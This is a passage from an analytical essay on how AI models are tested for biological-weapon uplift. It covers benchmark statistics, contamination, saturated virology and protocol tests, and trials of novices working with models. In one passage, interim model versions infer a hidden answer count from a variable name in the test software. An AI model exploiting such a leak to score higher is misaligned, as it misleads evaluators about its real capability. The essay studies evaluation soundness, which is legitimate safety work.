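(variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n.

More attempts at each question reduce only the variance within questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. Even unlimited attempts would remove only two-thirds of the total variance from a single attempt at each question.

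OpenAI's approach is correct if the questions in the test are all it wants to know about. If specialists chose five tasks because those are the ones that matter, there is no larger set to generalize to. But a broader claim, such as that a model has mastered formulation, goes beyond the questions tested, so the evidence for it depends on which questions were chosen.

Statisticians disagree about how to calculate the margin of error for short tests. Miller recommends the standard formula, which works well when there are many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed in simulations that this formula fails on short tests. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, neither of which shrinks to zero width at a perfect score. For ten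 right answers out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. These methods are just as easy to use, so developers have little reason not to adopt them.

Wrong answer keys lower the highest score a good model can get. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%, and one that scores 88% is already close to the maximum. Planned Obsolescence cites reviews of two well-known tests. Only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, had uncontroversially correct answers, and only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, were free of errors.

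Not every error changes which answer is marked correct, so the real ceilings are probably higher than those figures. But near the ceiling, a better model may score lower. ChatGPT agent got 91.4% on a test of general facts where o3 got 95.4%. OpenAI looked into this and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the answer key.

### Contamination

A model can also reach the ceiling through contamination, which means it had access to the answers. Its training data may have included the test questions or similar ones, or it may have found the answers by searching the web during the test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends checking that a model's performance doesn't drop sharply once testers control for such shortcuts.

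OpenAI measured how web searches affected deep research's performance on a set of hacking challenges. When it removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 39% on the college-level challenges and from 29.6% to 17.7% on the professional ones. After this correction, browsing gave no clear advantage over working offline. The corrected figures may be slightly too low, because the model might have solved some of those challenges without the online help, but that help clearly had a large effect.

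In biology, the effect looked much smaller at first. OpenAI made a harder version of 108 ProtocolQA questions that required written answers. Deep research scored 28% on it with browsing and 27% without, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had made little difference. But that comparison can only detect answers found during the test, because answers learned in training would have raised both scores.

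Two months later, the helpful-only version of o3 scored 43% on the same test with browsing. It was the only model to beat the median expert, who scored 42%. In July, OpenAI reported that o3's score was lower after "further decontamination efforts" and that every model was now below the median expert. OpenAI's text did not give the new score, so the drop may have been just over one point or much larger.

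The original 1-point lead could easily have been chance, because the standard error for a score of 43% on 108 questions is almost 5 points. But anyone who treated the expert median as the threshold for concern would have concluded in April that o3 had crossed it, and in July that the same model had not.

Keeping the questions secret, as OpenAI did with its long-form set, prevents a model from looking up the answers but doesn't necessarily delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, though only four of their 60 tests were private, too few to be conclusive. Among tests of a similar age, those written by experts and those with more questions were less saturated.

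Removing contamination can also go too far if it discards answers the model reached by finding a useful scientific paper, since an attacker could get the same help from it. Finding the answer key online does make a score misleading, because a real attacker's problem has no answer key. On a set of 350 unpublished virology questions, OpenAI found that browsing improved deep research's score by helping it find useful papers.

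## Harder tests built to replace saturated ones

Test makers can make a saturated test useful again by marking it more strictly, writing harder questions, or replacing the questions with tasks for the model to carry out. SecureBio, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried all three, and most of the new tests distinguished between models for a while. Several are now becoming saturated too. The new tests also concentrate on laboratory work, which leaves some of the five stages with almost no automatic tests.

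### A stricter answer format

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, about practical work with viruses. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and overtly hazardous material, and included only methods that could be used for both medicine and misuse. The test relates most directly to magnification, one of the five stages.

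In an older version that OpenAI used, the model chose one answer, and experts averaged about 40%. In the current version, it must select every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI reports that 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on this version.

The new format leaves much less room for luck. A blind guess among five statements is right 1 time in 5 if exactly one is correct, but only 1 time in 31 if any combination of one or more could be correct. The format also gives less credit for partial knowledge. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five right 22% of the time, which is close to the experts' average. With 89% accuracy on each statement, that rises to 56%, which is about what GPT-6 Astra scored. On these assumptions, Astra is only 15 points more accurate than the experts on single statements, though its score is two and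 a half times theirs.

Mistakes in the answer key compound in the same way. If the key were wrong about 3% of the statements, a virologist who judged every statement correctly would score about 86% on questions with five statements.

| Model | Date of report | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | SecureBio |
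| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | September 2026 | 57.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |

The test no longer helps decide whether a model has reached OpenAI's High capability level, because o3 had already passed the indicative threshold in 2025. That threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who took the test. In SecureBio's testing, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before.

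The test is still useful for following progress over a year or more, since the best scores have risen about 15 points since o3, but it is much less useful for ranking the current leaders. With 322 questions, the standard error for a score near 58% is almost 3 points, so Astra and Mythos 5.1 are effectively tied. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order although neither model had changed. Anthropic rightly didn't consider the differences meaningful.

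SecureBio has also made a second version of the test. Astra scored 57.7% on it, almost the same as on the first, so the new version doesn't seem to be much harder for the best models.

### Protocols that nobody has published

TroubleshootingBench is designed to keep models from relying on procedures they saw in training. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. The scientists then introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. The model has to explain in its own words what went wrong and how to fix it. There are 52 protocols with three questions each, for a total of 156. Like the virology test, it mainly tests skills relevant to magnification, though some of the same skills matter at any stage where an attacker would need a laboratory.

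Twelve other PhD scientists took the test to provide a baseline. Their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, which OpenAI uses as its indicative threshold. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only twelve people. If they were a random sample of such experts, we could say with about 90% confidence only that the true 80th percentile lies between the sixth-best score and the best.

Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% if refusals count as successes. OpenAI thinks the test may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it. These scores leave plenty of room to improve, so OpenAI's view makes sense only if "saturation" again means that scores have passed the threshold.

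Even Astra's 12-point margin over the threshold is a little less certain than it looks. If all 156 questions were independent, the standard error of its score would be 4 points. But a model that misunderstands a protocol may miss all three questions about it. At the extreme, if a model always gets all three right or all three wrong, the test has in effect only 52 independent questions, and the standard error is about 7 points.

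The results look odd beside those for the written-answer version of ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols.

| Test | Expert at the 80th percentile | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The human experts did worse on the unpublished protocols, but Astra did better. If models depended mainly on remembering published procedures, Astra should have done worse on them too. It may be good at reasoning about experiments it has never seen, in which case using unpublished protocols reduces its advantage less than OpenAI hoped.

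The marking of ProtocolQA could also be too strict. Astra scored about the same on it as o3 had in April 2025, although OpenAI's later checks for contamination make the two scores hard to compare exactly. Because models have improved at nearly everything else, a flat score is a reason to recheck the answer key. ProtocolQA is the only one of OpenAI's four High tests that Astra did not pass, but that result is not very reassuring.

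OpenAI may already have a replacement. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes Labwork Bench, a private test in which the model has to connect changes in real laboratory procedures with their results. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for approved life scientists, scored 63.2%, and GPT-5.5, the general model it was built on, scored 55.8%. OpenAI presents this as evidence that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is useful to scientists, and reports its risk tests separately. But Labwork Bench tests much the same skill as TroubleshootingBench, and it at least distinguishes the specialized model from the general one.

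### Knowledge that few people have

Another way to make a test harder is to ask about things that only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio's World-Class Bio has 96 questions of this kind, in areas such as experimental design and inference from one species to another. The model answers in its own words. The rubric lists points that an answer must contain and others that it must not, so a model can't earn marks by mentioning everything it knows.

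The test doesn't correspond to any one stage, but it is closest to ideation and to the design of new threats, which OpenAI's list of stages leaves out. Its results are therefore more relevant to Critical and CB-2, which concern experts and novel weapons, than to help for novices.

Comparing models with people is hard here because nobody is an expert in all 96 subjects. Specialists often answer only the questions in their own field. GPT-5.5 outperformed every specialist except one, who answered only two questions, too few to show that this person was better than the model.

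GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 68%, which SecureBio put at about nine points above GPT-5.5, the largest gain on any of its four knowledge tests. GPT-6 Astra, a newer and generally stronger model, scored lower, at 61.6%.

There are at least two harmless explanations for the drop. With 96 questions, the standard error for a score in this range is about 5 points, so a 6-point difference between two models may reflect the choice of questions more than the models' knowledge of biology. SecureBio's 0.6-point margin for the pre-release GPT-5.5 seems to cover only the variation between attempts. The scores also leave out refused questions, so if Astra and Sol refused different questions, they in effect took slightly different tests.

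About a third of the marks on World-Class Bio remain unearned, and the test isn't obviously saturating. Making it harder would be difficult because fewer people can write questions that require rarer knowledge, and even fewer can spot errors in the answer key. At some point the key would rest on one specialist's judgment, and a model's answer marked wrong would differ only from that specialist's opinion.

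### Work done with tools

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can carry out technical work on a computer. It gives models programming tools and three kinds of task: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, solving a problem about the screening of DNA orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. A program checks the finished work, so the marks don't depend on a human or an autograder. All three tasks belong to the acquisition stage and cover only part of it.

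The human baseline took 175 hours of work by biologists who had a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming.

| Task | Human average (out of 1) | Number of people | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA design | 0.33 | 12 | 1.00 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Screening | 0.22 | 13 | Lower than on the other tasks |
| Laboratory robot | 0.20 | 9 | 1.00 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

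Liu and colleagues report that all eight models beat the median expert on all three tasks. On screening, however, three models refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90%, so only four models' scores give much support to that claim. Claude Opus 4.6 also refused more than half of its attempts at DNA design, and its perfect score covers only the rest.

The people who attempted the tasks probably could have done better. They had at most five hours per task and averaged almost exactly that (175 hours over about 35 attempts), which suggests that many of them ran out of time. They earned $200 per task, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* acknowledges that their motivation and programming ability varied, and that the models beat them most consistently at programming. An attacker who knew some biology but couldn't program might get a lot of help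 from such a model, but a biologist's low score on a programming task isn't good evidence that the biology was hard.

The marking favored the human participants in one respect, because the testers corrected those participants' simple programming mistakes, such as wrong indentation, before scoring. When SecureBio later ran GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench, the model sometimes made the same kind of mistake in its submissions. If nobody corrected those, GPT-5.5 lost marks that a person would have kept.

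Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using an ordinary commercial kit and the older model o4-mini-high. An assistant told the model where everything was, ran its code and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better than it had in simulation, apparently because it didn't always check its work in simulation, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning the code until it ran. Passing on an error message takes no special knowledge, but someone still had to own the robot and set it up.

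Models that are no longer the newest have already reached the maximum score on two of the three tasks. SecureBio has a more advanced screening task, on which the helpful-only versions of Astra and Sol scored 0.728 and 0.726. One of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen receive full marks, but SecureBio's experts were unsure it would work in practice.

Tests built on longer tasks have saturated less. OpenAI reports that, on six tasks that required rebuilding published biological AI tools, Astra's helpful-only version recovered 83% of the original performance and Sol recovered 69%. SecureBio had earlier reported 82% for Sol, presumably on a different set of tasks, so the scores are comparable only when both models are tested on the same tasks.

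### Anthropic's automated tests

For known weapons, Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test, two long-form virology tasks and a screening test. The long-form tasks are agentic, and in each one the model must design a whole process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable.

In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. Older models had crossed the threshold long before, though these scores alone could suggest it had only just been crossed. *Section 2*, a web summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, gives a range of 0.79 to 1.00 across the models tested then. So five months before Mythos 5.1's results, at least one less capable model had earned full marks on at least one task.

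These scores are saturated in that they no longer rise with ability. Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5 gave shorter answers, which may be part of the reason. There are also only two tasks, and another pair on the same subject could easily rank the same models differently.

On the screening test, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for 1 of 10 targets, well short of the 10 that Anthropic requires even for its lower level of concern. But Anthropic doubts that the automatic marking reflects real success, because it may fail valid work and pass work that would not function. Neither a low score nor a high one is therefore good evidence of the model's ability. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

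Anthropic's two automated tests for novel weapons are less saturated. One is the biological sequence modelling task, which Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics has given to 57 people from the top of the American job market. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged above the 75th percentile of that group but did not consistently match the 90th.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 results, objects that this comparison may be unfair to the models. People could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of computer time and a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The review estimates that the people had between two and ten times the resources. The objection is a good one because models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer. Anthropic could answer it cheaply by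 rerunning the test with more time and tokens.

The review agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. Its greater concern was that Anthropic had introduced no new automatic test for that threshold since 28 May 2026, so the judgement depends largely on a few experts. Later releases haven't clearly changed this. Anthropic found only modest differences between Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 across its biological and chemical tests. The passages thezvi quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card describe long exercises with expert teams, in which no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Those exercises aren't close to saturation but are far too slow to run on every version of a model.

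### Experiments as the answer key

For its Critical threshold, OpenAI has tried comparing the model's predictions with measurements from real experiments rather than with an expert's answers. Nobody needs to know the results in advance, so the test doesn't become useless when models overtake the people who wrote it. Most of the measurements are unpublished, so a model can't look them up.

OpenAI used four such tests for GPT-6 Astra.

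| What the model predicts | Astra's best result | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect a protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How viruses interact with host cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects only bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, so these are the only tests in its card that could still support an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The strength of that argument depends on the thresholds, which OpenAI calls preliminary. OpenAI based the thresholds for the three newest tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also describes the experiments as less directly relevant to threats than the abilities they stand for, which is a drawback of using harmless experiments.

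OpenAI has given different thresholds at different times for two of the older design tests. In one, the model has to pick out the protein that binds to a target from five similar candidates. OpenAI's June 2026 card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 proposed 50% as the level of concern, but in September OpenAI described the threshold it had used in the past as 30%. In the other, the model competes with a free DNA-design program, and the threshold was an 80% win rate in June and 90% in the September account. OpenAI didn't explain either difference. The scores were far below all of these thresholds, so the differences didn't affect the result, but they could with a stronger model.

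OpenAI is retiring both of those tests. In the DNA test, the answer key came from another AI model, so a high score could have meant that the new model had learned to copy the old one's mistakes. The protein test was supposed to hide how many of the five candidates were correct, but some interim versions inferred from a variable name in the test software that there was only one. Keeping the data secret had prevented the usual kind of contamination, but it didn't prevent this leak. Knowing that only one candidate is correct raises the success rate of a blind guess from about 3% to 20%.

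### A finer division of the path

These tests were built separately, and nobody designed them to cover the whole path to harm together. Liu and colleagues argue that a good set of tasks should follow the steps of such a path, and they say their three tasks don't.

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, published in late 2025, first divides the path to a biological threat into many more tasks than OpenAI's five stages, then ties test questions to those tasks. This design is called a task-query architecture in the framework's first paper. The first benchmark covers bacterial threats. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which is about open-weight models, cites the framework's first paper.

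Listing each task separately shows which ones have no questions. With only five stages, a few questions about one part of formulation can be mistaken for a test of all of it. A bacterial benchmark also adds coverage, because the Virology Capabilities Test and Anthropic's long-form tasks are both about viruses, and skill with viruses doesn't guarantee skill with bacteria.

The drawback is that each score is based on fewer questions. Suppose a model answers half of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. With five stages of 200 questions each, a stage score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 100 tasks of 10 questions each, the standard error of a task score is about 16 points. Scores for single tasks would then be too noisy to compare, and testers would have to group the tasks again before drawing conclusions.

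Grouping tasks can also distort the overall score. If production is split into 30 tasks and release into 5, a plain average over tasks gives production six times the weight of release, although nothing about the danger justifies that. Using five coarse stages avoids this imbalance, but only because someone chose that number at the start.

### Formulation and release

Coverage of OpenAI's five stages has become uneven across the new tests. Assigning each test to a stage is approximate, since most of the test makers didn't have those stages in mind.

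| Stage | Newer automatic tests that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Ideation | World-Class Bio and the design tests, indirectly |
| Acquisition | ABC-Bench, Anthropic's long-form virology tasks |
| Magnification | Virology Capabilities Test, TroubleshootingBench |
| Formulation | None directly |
| Release | None |

Formulation and release still appear in OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge, which covers all five stages. If the questions are evenly divided, each stage has about 12. OpenAI is considering retiring this test and others. If it retires this one without a similar replacement, its published automatic tests will no longer cover the last two stages.

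The imbalance is understandable. Troubleshooting is also part of ordinary, harmless laboratory work, so testers can write hundreds of questions about it and publish the scores without much worry. A harmless version of planning a release is much harder to find, and a good set of questions on it would itself be dangerous to keep. OpenAI has also concentrated on laboratory skill because it regards this as one of the main bottlenecks for novices.

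Models are not known to be weak at the missing stages. According to Anthropic, the experts who tried to develop harmful scenarios with Mythos 5.1 described it as very strong at choosing scenarios, at logistics and at the practical side of an operation. Their complaints were mostly about its scientific judgement, such as guesses presented as figures and errors of scale. Ratings from a small panel are weaker evidence than a good test would be, but they are most of what the company has published about the final stages.

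## Trials with people, on screen and in the laboratory

A model's test scores show what it can write, but not what people can do with its help. By 2026, researchers had compared people with and without models on test questions, written plans and laboratory work. Novices with models answered test questions far better than novices without them, but were no more likely to finish the laboratory work.

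Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks for SecureBio and the data company Scale AI (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had novices write attack plans. Anthropic gave harder written tasks to biologists with PhD-level training. Brackets in the table give 95% intervals, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

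| Trial | People | Comparison | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Up to 13 hours per task | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without; risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | 139 novices | Internet only | One or two planning days | No material uplift |
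| Anthropic, protocol trial | 28 biologists | Internet only | 16 hours | 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6; no interval given |
| Anthropic, scenario trial | 10 biologists | None described | Up to 16 hours | No plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

### Novices answering test questions

Zhang and colleagues tested two groups of novices. Ten people with no science background, whose degrees were in subjects such as English and film, answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between access to models and access to the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding task each, with or without models. Participants with access to models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

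Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, so correct answers were about three and a half times as common, which is still a large effect.

| Test | Internet only | Internet and models |
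|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA design, from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Models made no clear difference on the long-form virology task. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they suspect that this removed much of what a model could have added. If so, much of the help that novices get from models is in finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused, so this result is less reliable than the others.

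Novices using models beat the expert average on three of the four tests for which one was available. On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The comparison favors the novices because they had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. Even so, it is striking that people with degrees in literature or psychology came close to virologists.

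Models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of ordinary laboratory methods, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices may have overruled correct answers or failed to tell which of several models was right. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a hard general test, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But a few participants found questions from that test posted online in full, and the researchers stopped using it early.

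Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and the two together, because measured uplift may come from people simply passing along the model's answers. About 80% of the participants with models said they had got direct answers to key questions. A participant can get full marks on a written test by copying a correct answer, but would still have to do the work in a laboratory.

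Novices also trusted their answers too much. When novices using models said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 45%, compared with about 35% for those without models. This overconfidence could be a bigger problem in a laboratory than on a test, because acting on a wrong answer could waste weeks of work.

### Novices in a laboratory

From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The first group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

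The five tasks were harmless versions of the work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practiced measuring small volumes, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured genetic material. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model.

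Before the trial, the researchers chose as their main outcome whether a participant finished all three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so, as did five of the 76 without. The risk ratio, the success rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

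The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a rough calculation, it would have needed about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

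The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. About 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

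### How a gain on one step can disappear by the end

Suppose 100 people with a model and 100 without one try a three-step procedure. The model raises the share who pass the first step from 55% to 75% but doesn't help with the other two. In both groups, half of those who reach the second step pass it, and a quarter of those who reach the third step pass it.

| | Without a model | With a model | Gap in standard errors |
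|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the first step | 55 | 75 | 3.0 |
| Finish all three | About 7 | About 9 | 0.6 |

The model raises both rates by the same proportion, about 36%, but only the first gap is statistically significant. Reliably detecting the gap at the end would take about 1,500 people in each group. A trial that recorded only who finished would probably find no significant effect, although the model had clearly helped.

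Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with AI models than without them had reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so one capable person is counted at many steps. A statistical model of how far people got is more informative. For each of the four tasks, it gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI models helped.

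The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They therefore think a modest benefit is likely, and that the average effect is probably no more than about 2.6-fold. Because they planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, it carries less weight than the main result.

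Help with early steps matters if the people who get further would succeed given more time, but much less if they would all be stopped by the same later obstacle. An eight-week trial can't show which is the case, but a longer one might.

### Trials of written plans

Gupta and colleagues measured separately whether a model helped people write an attack plan and whether it helped them improve one. They first compared 49 people who had a model from the start with 90 who had only the internet, then had 45 of those 90 revise their plans with the model on a second day. They counted uplift as material only if the same measure rose significantly, and by at least 10% of its scale, in both comparisons.

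No biology measure met that standard. The same design did show material uplift for radiological weapons, so it could detect an effect. But the standard is demanding, because a model that greatly improved new plans but not old ones would fail it. The revision test also had no group that revised its plans without a model, so any gain on the second day could have come partly from the extra time. That flaw would normally exaggerate a model's help, so the lack of material uplift in biology is a little more convincing.

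Since at least 2025, Anthropic has run trials in which people write plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Among the seven developers compared, only Anthropic got credit for such a trial.

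In the protocol trial that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, biologists without weapons expertise each wrote a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make it fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten with the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet.

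None of the procedures would have worked as written. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 failures as its level for notable capability, and the best procedure had two. The best one written with Opus 4.6 also had two, so the newer model improved the average but not the best result. Fewer mistakes would still help someone who corrected the procedure while trying it. Anthropic adds that a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect procedure and carrying it out, because the work is difficult for experts too.

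These groups were small, so differences between them need cautious interpretation. In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than people using Opus 4.6. Both groups had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days instead of three. The schedule, the choice of participants or chance could explain that difference, as well as part of the apparent gain from Mythos Preview.

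In five runs without a person, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. These runs had extra tools, so the comparison isn't exact. But the result agrees with the novice study, in which models often did better alone, and suggests that PhD-level training added little on this task.

In the scenario trials, participants had to write complete plans for a catastrophe. Ten biologists worked with Mythos Preview, and graders found technical gaps even in the best plans. For the Mythos 5 trial in June 2026, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. Every team's plan had critical gaps. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, strongest for delivering and spreading an agent and weakest for acquiring and producing it.

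Release has few automatic tests, so these teams' reports are useful evidence that models may help there, but they rest on the teams' own impressions. Neither scenario trial describes an internet-only group, so neither can show how much the model improved the plans.

Anthropic's exercise on protecting crops has the same limitation, because every team had the model. In June, two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. If the two kinds of team were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September with five teams, the specialists did slightly better. The two rounds suggest that any remaining advantage for specialists on this task is small.

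Graders of the June exercise estimated that the work, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In September, according to Anthropic, seven of the nine participants who were asked thought they could not have completed the task without the model. These are informed opinions, but having a few teams work without a model would have provided a measurement of how much it helped.

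### Why the results differ

Newer models can't explain the difference between the novice study and the laboratory trial, because both used much the same models, from around the middle of 2025. The kind of work is a more likely explanation. Participants succeeded on the written tests by submitting the right text, but in the laboratory they had to notice when something looked wrong, handle materials correctly and repeat the work over many days.

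Hong and colleagues found signs of this in how people worked. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, or any other resource, probably because a video can show how to do something by hand. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models lost some faith in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Bad written advice, as well as a lack of manual skill, held people back in the laboratory. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder than planned, and models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for that task. Newer models may be able to correct these errors.

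The participants' starting points also differed. In the novice study, nobody who answered the written questions had a science degree in biology, and the internet-only scores on the virology test were close to what blind guessing would give, which left a lot of room for improvement. Half of the laboratory participants, by contrast, studied a biological science. Most of the test-takers were paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Low motivation may have hurt them more when they had to search for an answer than when a model supplied one, which would exaggerate the uplift.

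People's skill with models is harder to assess. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training, but 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model find the problem. People who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That comparison is weak evidence, since its interval is wide and people may have asked for more help because they were struggling. A better test would randomly assign some participants to much more training.

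Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion from its own trials. It finds that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several attempts, and that results quickly get worse when the user guides the model poorly. It therefore gives less weight to impressive scores and to results from short-term use.

The harmless tasks are another source of uncertainty. In the laboratory trial, participants didn't have to obtain equipment, set up a laboratory or use the product of one task in the next. An attacker would have to do all of this in secret. But an attacker could study in the evenings, ask people for help and work for longer than eight weeks. It is unclear which of these differences matters more.

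Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers check stand-in tasks by showing that results on one harmless task predict results on similar ones before applying the results to a dangerous task. As an example, they propose that the predictions should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance. That is a modest standard, but none of these trials reports such a check.

### What this means for a saturated written stage

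Even when models saturate the written test for a stage, people who use them may still do much worse. In mid-2025, the best model scored about 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while novices who could use models of that generation scored 28% on a sample of its questions. In the laboratory, access to similar models did not detectably increase the number of people who finished. A model's near-perfect score on magnification, for example, is therefore not an estimate of how many novices could produce anything.

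The laboratory trial is also too imprecise to show that a saturated stage is safe. The interval for its main result extends to 2.62 times the completion rate without models, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a fivefold increase as the limit but fail one with a doubling as the limit. Without models, 6.6% of novices finished, so the top of the interval would mean that about 17% finished with them.

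Even a precise trial would cover only the stages it tested. The laboratory tasks mostly concern magnification, leave out most of acquisition, and don't cover formulation or release. The trials also involved only novices, so they didn't test whether a model would help trained biologists more in the laboratory. It might, because trained biologists could probably recognize more of the model's mistakes and already have the manual skills that novices lack.

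### How quickly a trial goes out of date

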